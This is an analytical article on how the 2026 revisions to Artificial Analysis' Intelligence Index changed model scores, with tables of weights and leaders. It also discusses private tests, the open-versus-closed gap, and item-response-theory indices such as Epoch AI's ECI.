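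No company has held a long lead in this period. GPT-4 topped the ECI for about a year from March 2023, and the next-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months.

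## Why the top score fell from 73 to 50, and how later revisions changed the scale

The best score on the Intelligence Index fell from 73 to 50 in January 2026 because Artificial Analysis replaced three easy tests with three hard ones and gave more weight to tests on which models did badly. VentureBeat described the drop as a deliberate recalibration to leave room for improvement. GPT-5.2 was at the top both before and after the revision, and its scores on the seven remaining tests did not change.

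### The three tests that left

MMLU-Pro has 12,000 graduate-level questions in 14 subjects. Each has ten possible answers, so guessing earns 10%. On Artificial Analysis' *MMLU-Pro Benchmark*, Gemini 3 Pro has the highest score, 89.8%, and Claude Opus 4.5 has 89.5%. Gemini 3 Pro also scored 89.5% at low reasoning effort, so the amount of reasoning hardly affected its score.

AIME 2025 consists of the 30 problems from that year's American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for high school students. Artificial Analysis ran each problem ten times, and its *AIME 2025 Benchmark* gives GPT-5.2 a score of 99.0%, or 297 correct answers in 300 attempts. Some reports give 96.88%, but 300 attempts can't produce that score, so it must come from another tester. The test had been in the index for only five months, since August 2025, when it replaced two older sets of mathematics problems,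 AIME 2024 and MATH-500.

LiveCodeBench keeps collecting new problems from programming contest websites, so that models are less likely to have seen them in training. Gemini 3 Pro has the best score in Artificial Analysis' *LiveCodeBench*, at 91.7%, and GPT-5.2 scored 88.9%. Much stronger models have since done no better. In Vals AI's *LiveCodeBench* (2026), a separate run of the same test, Claude Fable 5 scored 89.8% and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 88.5%, although they were 14 points apart on version 4.1 of the Intelligence Index.

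These tests had little left to measure. Perfect scores on all three would have raised GPT-5.2's total by only 2.5 points.

### Where the 23 points went

This calculation requires the weights of version 3.0, which the company's current methodology page no longer lists. The ten tests probably had equal weights of 10% each. LLMBase lists GPT-5.2's scores on all of them, and their simple average is 73.0 with the January figure for Terminal-Bench Hard, which matches the published total. Claude Opus 4.5's total of 70 also fits equal weights if it averaged about 90% on AIME 2025 and LiveCodeBench.

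The table changes one thing at a time, using GPT-5.2's scores from January.

| Step | GPT-5.2's total | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Version 3.0, ten tests with equal weights | 73.0 | |
| Remove MMLU-Pro, AIME 2025 and LiveCodeBench | 65.0 | −8.0 |
| Add GDPval-AA, AA-Omniscience and CritPt, still with equal weights | 54.5 | −10.5 |
| Apply the weights of version 4.0 | 50.5 | −4.0 |

More than four fifths of the fall came from replacing three tests on which GPT-5.2 averaged 92% with three on which it averaged 30%. The new weights lowered the total further by giving hard tests a larger share of the index. Terminal-Bench Hard, where GPT-5.2 scored 44%, rose from 10% of the index to 16.7%, while GPQA Diamond, where it scored 90%, fell from 10% to 6.25%.

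The points attributed to reweighting and to the new tests depend on which step comes first. If the new proportions are applied to the seven remaining tests before the three new ones are added, reweighting accounts for 6.0 points of the drop and the new tests for 8.4. Removing the old tests lowers the score by 8.0 points in either case.

The change lowered some models' scores more than others. Claude lost about 21 points and Gemini 3 Pro lost 25. Gemini had the best scores on two of the three removed tests, and it averaged 26% on the new tests, compared with 31% for Claude.

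### The leaders on version 4.0

The top score then rose for five months on a nearly fixed set of tests. Claude Opus 4.6 took the lead in February, ranking first in office work, terminal coding and research physics, The Decoder reported. According to *Gemini Takes the Lead*, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview overtook it the same month and cost the same as Gemini 3 Pro.

By the end of May, Claude Opus 4.8 led with 61, followed by GPT-5.5 with 60. Two websites copied these figures from the company's data a week apart. lmlearning.cn gives whole numbers for 31 May, and MEO Advisors' *AA Intelligence Index* (2026) gives 61.4 and 60.2 for 7 June. Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.7 Max came next, with less than a point between them.

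Claude Fable 5 took the lead in the last week of version 4.0. On 10 June, Artificial Analysis put it nearly five points ahead of any other lab's best model, which implies a score of about 65.

### The break in June

Six days later, Artificial Analysis released version 4.1, and every model in the next table scored at least five points lower. The version 4.0 scores come from MEO Advisors, except GPT-5.2's, which is its score of 51.3 after the corrections to that version. GPT-5.2's version 4.1 score is LLMBase's figure from July.

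| Model | Version 4.0 | Version 4.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.4 | 56 | −5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 60.2 | 55 | −5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 57.2 | 46 | −11 |
| MiniMax M3 | 54.7 | 44 | −11 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 53.8 | 42 | −12 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 51.5 | 44 | −8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 51.3 | 42.2 | −9 |

A revision would preserve the order if it took the same number of points from every model. But the gap between two models A and B is a weighted sum of their gaps on each test:

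Index(A) − Index(B) = w₁(A₁ − B₁) + w₂(A₂ − B₂) + …

Changing a weight or a test changes one of these terms, and the sum can switch sign. DeepSeek V4 Pro was more than two points behind MiMo-V2.5-Pro on version 4.0 and two points ahead on version 4.1, although neither model had changed.

Artificial Analysis presented version 4.1 as a shift toward agents. GPT-5.2's score fell because the company replaced or upgraded three tests that made up half the index: GDPval-AA, Terminal-Bench Hard and τ²-Bench Telecom. With the new weights and the old tests, it would have scored about 52, slightly more than before. The test changes lowered that by ten points, so its average on that half of the index must have fallen from 58% to about 38%.

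Some of this was only a change of units. The new GDPval-AA scale set human performance at 1000, which lowered the leading models' ratings by about 240 points. The index still counted a rating of 500 as zero, so GPT-5.2 probably lost more than two index points without doing worse against any other model.

Gemini 3.1 Pro's 11-point fall is harder to break down. AA-Omniscience accounted for only about 0.2 points. Most of the rest probably came from the same three agent tests, since Gemini had scored far below Claude on office work.

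### Six revisions in five months

The table is based on Artificial Analysis's version history and launch announcements. Its last column shows the total weight of tests with private questions or answers. Version 5.0.1 only regraded CritPt v2, so its row has no new leader.

| Version | Date in 2026 | Tests added | Tests removed | Leader at launch | Private |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | 5 January | GDPval-AA, AA-Omniscience, CritPt | MMLU-Pro, AIME 2025, LiveCodeBench | GPT-5.2, 50 | 19% |
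| 4.1 | 16 June | Terminal-Bench 2.1, τ³-Banking | Terminal-Bench Hard, τ²-Bench Telecom, IFBench | Claude Fable 5, 60 | 18% |
| 4.1.1 | 6 August | None | None | Claude Opus 5, 63 | 18% |
| 4.2 | 4 September | AA-Briefcase, GDP.pdf | GPQA Diamond | Claude Fable 5.1 | 40% |
| 4.3 | September | AutomationBench-AA, Terminal-Bench 4.0 | τ³-Banking, Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, 53 | 45% |
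| 5.0 | 27 October | FrontierCode 2.0, Terminal-Bench-Science, HLE-Diamond, CritPt v2 | GDPval-AA, SciCode, AA-LCR, Humanity's Last Exam, CritPt | Claude Opus 5.5, 58 | 60% |
| 5.0.1 | November | None | None | – | 60% |

Claude Fable 5 was not available to users when version 4.1 came out, so Claude Opus 4.8 was the best model anyone could use. Two smaller patches in September, 4.3.1 and 4.3.2, changed the judges and how Elo ratings were calculated. By late November, version 5.0.2 appeared on the company's website.

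In its announcement of version 4.2, Artificial Analysis wrote that it had held back changes to keep the index stable through several major model launches. It then brought forward parts of version 5.0 because the leading models were improving quickly.

The September revisions lowered scores again. Claude Opus 5 fell from 63 on version 4.1.1 to 51 on version 4.3. In August, Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, noted that DeepSeek's V4 Pro 0813 scored 53, one point ahead of GPT-5.6 Luna. On version 4.3, Luna scored 38 and the DeepSeek model scored 36.

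GPT-6 Astra's score rose from 53 on version 4.3 to 57 on version 5.0, both at max effort. Much of the gain came from CritPt, because its new form let models run code. GPT-6 Astra scored 72% on the new form, while no model had scored above 36% on the original. CritPt has a weight of 10%, so that difference is worth at least 3.6 index points.

### The new tests

AA-Briefcase has the joint highest weight in version 5.0, at 15%. It simulates business projects that last several weeks, with 91 tasks in four scenarios. For each task, an agent has to find what it needs among files such as chat logs, spreadsheets, interview transcripts and board papers. The agent has up to 500 turns and no internet access. Models do each task separately, and in later weeks they may all receive the same finished files from earlier work, so that their earlier mistakes don't affect later tasks.

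Artificial Analysis grades the results in two ways. One judge checks the work against pass-or-fail criteria, and other judges compare two models' work, once for the quality of the analysis and once for presentation. To combine these, the company turns the pass rates into imaginary matches between models and calculates a single Elo rating. Claude Sonnet 5.5 led in October with 1812, which converts to a score of 66%.

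This separates correctness from polish better than GDPval-AA did. But the judge that applies the criteria doesn't receive the project's source files. It is instructed to check that citations are present and specific, not that the cited files support them.

AutomationBench-AA (5%) uses 657 private tasks from Zapier, a company whose software connects business applications. An agent works in simulated versions of programs such as Gmail, Slack and Salesforce. Each task has objectives and guardrails, which the agent must not break. For example, a task to update one customer's record might have a guardrail against changing any other record. An agent that breaks a guardrail scores zero for the task. Otherwise, its score is the share of objectives it completes.

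In September GPT-6 Astra scored 68.5% on this measure but completed only 41.6% of the tasks in full without breaking a guardrail. The index uses the first figure, although the second is more relevant to someone who wants to leave an agent unsupervised.

The 100 document-reading tasks in Surge AI's GDP.pdf (5%) draw on 4,592 pages, including tables, charts and footnotes. Experts wrote 1,275 criteria for the answers, about 13 per task. An answer passes only if it meets every criterion for its task, so a model can meet most criteria and still score low. If a model met each criterion 92% of the time, independently of the others, it would pass only about 35% of the tasks. The leader in October, Meta's Muse Wonder Full, scored 33%.

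FrontierCode 2.0 (15%), from the coding company Cognition, has 132 private tasks in real open-source projects. The standard is whether a maintainer, the person responsible for a project, would accept the change, so working code can still fail if, for instance, it is hard to maintain. Hidden tests and a list of criteria cover both whether the code works and whether it is acceptable in other ways, and a change that fails any blocking check scores zero. Claude Opus 5.5 led with 46%.

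Terminal-Bench-Science (15%) has 70 research tasks from five areas, including the life sciences, earth sciences and engineering. Experts wrote and reviewed the tasks, and the grading is all-or-nothing, as on Terminal-Bench. GPT-6 Astra led with 63%, and most open-weights models scored below 10%.

Small tests still make close rankings unreliable. Six of the nine tests in version 5.0 have fewer than 150 tasks, and a different selection of similar tasks could easily change a model's total score by 1.5 points. Claude Opus 5.5's one-point lead over GPT-6 Astra was therefore no more conclusive than GPT-5.2's lead in January.

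### The move to private tests

In version 4.0, only AA-Omniscience and CritPt had private questions or answers, and together they made up 18.75% of the index. Version 4.2 added AA-Briefcase and gave more weight to the other two, which raised the share of the index based on such tests to 40%. AutomationBench-AA raised it to 45%, and FrontierCode 2.0 raised it to 60%.

Keeping test questions private stops labs from downloading them and training on them, but the protection is incomplete. To test a model that runs only on its developer's servers, Artificial Analysis has to send the questions there, and a dishonest developer could keep them. Labs can also practice on similar tasks. For AA-Briefcase, the company has published a small set of examples, so labs know what kind of work to expect.

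Keeping test questions private also makes errors harder to find. Outside experts could read the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, which is how they discovered how many of its official answers were doubtful. Nobody outside Cognition, Artificial Analysis and their partners can check FrontierCode 2.0 in the same way. Private tests therefore require buyers to put more trust in the companies that run them than public tests did.

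### The gap between open and closed models

When version 5.0 came out, the gap between the leader and the best open-weights model grew from 3 points to 12. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 46. Moonshot had announced Kimi as an open-weights model but had not yet released the weights. The best models already available to download, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3, scored 32.

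The 3-point gap was recent. When version 4.3 launched, the leaders scored 53 and no open-weights model scored above 47. Kimi K3.1 Pro probably closed most of that gap in October, days before the new version reopened it.

Almost all of the new gap comes from four tests that Artificial Analysis added or rebuilt for version 5.0:

| Test | Weight | Claude Opus 5.5 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Gap in index points |
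|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench-Science | 15% | 59% | 34% | 3.8 |
| HLE-Diamond | 10% | 68% | 37% | 3.1 |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 15% | 46% | 28% or less | 2.7 or more |
| CritPt v2 (hard subset) | 10% | 61% | 45% | 1.6 |
| Other five tests | 50% | – | – | about 1 or less |

The FrontierCode figure for Kimi is based on the assumption that the company included Kimi in the comparison when it named DeepSeek V4.1 Flash the best open-weights model on that test, with a score of 28%.

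Part of the increase occurred because the scale stretched. Comparing the same model at two effort settings roughly measures this. Claude Sonnet 5.5 gained 20 points between low and max effort on version 4.3, and 29 on version 5.0. For GPT-6.1 Sol, the gain rose from 10 points to 20. If gaps between models grew in the same proportion, a 3-point gap would have become 4 to 6 points. The scale seems to have stretched in June too, when version 4.1 widened Claude Opus 4.8's lead over MiniMax M3 from 7 points to 12.

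Dropping GDPval-AA, which had made up a tenth of the index, also hurt Kimi, because Kimi's rating on that test was within ten points of the leader's.

A more serious possibility is that developers of open-weights models had tuned them to the older tests. Kimi K3.1 Pro's results on two similar tests fit this explanation. It led Terminal-Bench 4.0 with 67% but scored only 34% on the newer Terminal-Bench-Science. The greater weight on private tests can't be the whole explanation, because the two widest gaps are on two public tests, HLE-Diamond and Terminal-Bench-Science. Open-weights models had also done well on at least one private test, AutomationBench-AA, where GLM-5.3 was third in September, six points behind GPT-6 Astra.

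The remaining explanation is that the best closed models really are better at science and know more facts. The low score on HLE-Diamond, where half the questions test knowledge, supports this. The evidence favors a mixture of real weakness and a stretched scale, and tuning may plausibly contribute too. If open-weights models soon catch up on the public Terminal-Bench-Science but not on the private FrontierCode 2.0, tuning will look more likely.

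Artificial Analysis' *State of AI* found that the gap stayed steady through 2025, before these changes. That comparison used version 4.0 for all the models, so a change of tests could not have affected it.

### Keeping one scale over time

The top scores announced from December 2025 to October 2026 were 73, 50, 60, 63, 53 and 58. Plotting them on one chart would make it look as if AI had become worse. Subtracting a fixed amount at each revision doesn't correct this, because each model's score changed by a different amount.

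Running every old model on the new tests would solve this, but it is expensive, and some models are no longer available. Raschka found matching Artificial Analysis pages for 87 models in his gallery, but only 15 had a version 5.0 score in early November. The website Globaia had used the Intelligence Index for a chart of progress since 2023, but switched to Epoch AI's index in November because version 5.0 covered only the newest models.

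The data newsletter writer datamager compares AI benchmarks to the SAT, the American university entrance exam, which has new questions every year but keeps its scores comparable. Exams usually do this with item response theory, which estimates the difficulty of the questions and the ability of the test-takers together.

Epoch AI uses a model of this kind for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the method. Each AI model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α. The expected score is

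Score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Around that point, the score rises almost linearly with capability, at a rate set by the slope. It flattens out near 0% and 100%.

Suppose an old benchmark has a difficulty of 150, a new one has a difficulty of 170, and both have a slope of 0.1. A model with a capability of 160 would score 73% on the old benchmark and 27% on the new one. The software starts with only the scores and estimates the capabilities and difficulties that fit them best. It uses models tested on both benchmarks to estimate that the new one is 20 points harder, which lets it place a model tested only on the new benchmark on the same scale as one tested only on the old. If Artificial Analysis had calculated its scores this way in January, the harder benchmarks would have received higher difficulties and GPT-5.2's score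 would have stayed about the same.

Epoch AI's scale has arbitrary units and no maximum. Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Only differences between models' scores are meaningful.

The Progress Index, which Artificial Analysis launched with version 5.0, also uses item response theory. It draws on the company's own evaluations, so its data should be more consistent, because the company tests every model in the same way. The ECI combines dozens of benchmarks from many sources, so it covers more kinds of tests and depends less on one company's choices. The Progress Index chart in Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends* shows each model at its best effort setting, so it tracks what models can do regardless of price.

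Both methods need models that have taken both the old and the new tests, and if only a few have, the connection between the two ends of the scale is weak. The estimates can be imprecise even for famous models. Epoch AI puts GPT-4 at 126, with an interval from 121 to 130 that also includes the score of GPT-4o, released 14 months later.

Old scores can also change, because every score is re-estimated when new results are added. Globaia warns that ECI scores can shift by a few points between updates. A single capability score also cannot describe a model that is excellent at coding but poor at recalling facts. Contamination remains a problem too. Epoch AI's article *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* calls the work "just an early attempt in stitching AI benchmarks together". It also discloses that Google DeepMind, whose models are in the ranking, collaborated on the research and paid for it.

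The ECI nevertheless shows the gap between open and closed models more clearly, because it can be used to express the gap in time. Epoch AI gives DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weights model from April 2026, a score of 149.7, almost the same as that of GPT-5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months earlier. The interval for DeepSeek's score runs from 147 to 157, so the true delay could be considerably shorter.

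The ECI also shows no drop when the Intelligence Index fell from 73 to 50. Epoch AI scores GPT-5.2 at about 154 and GPT-5.4 Pro, released in March 2026, at 157.9, with an interval from 155 to 165. By mid-June, the best models had reached about 161. This rise was roughly as fast as the 20-point climb from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5, which took almost fourteen months.
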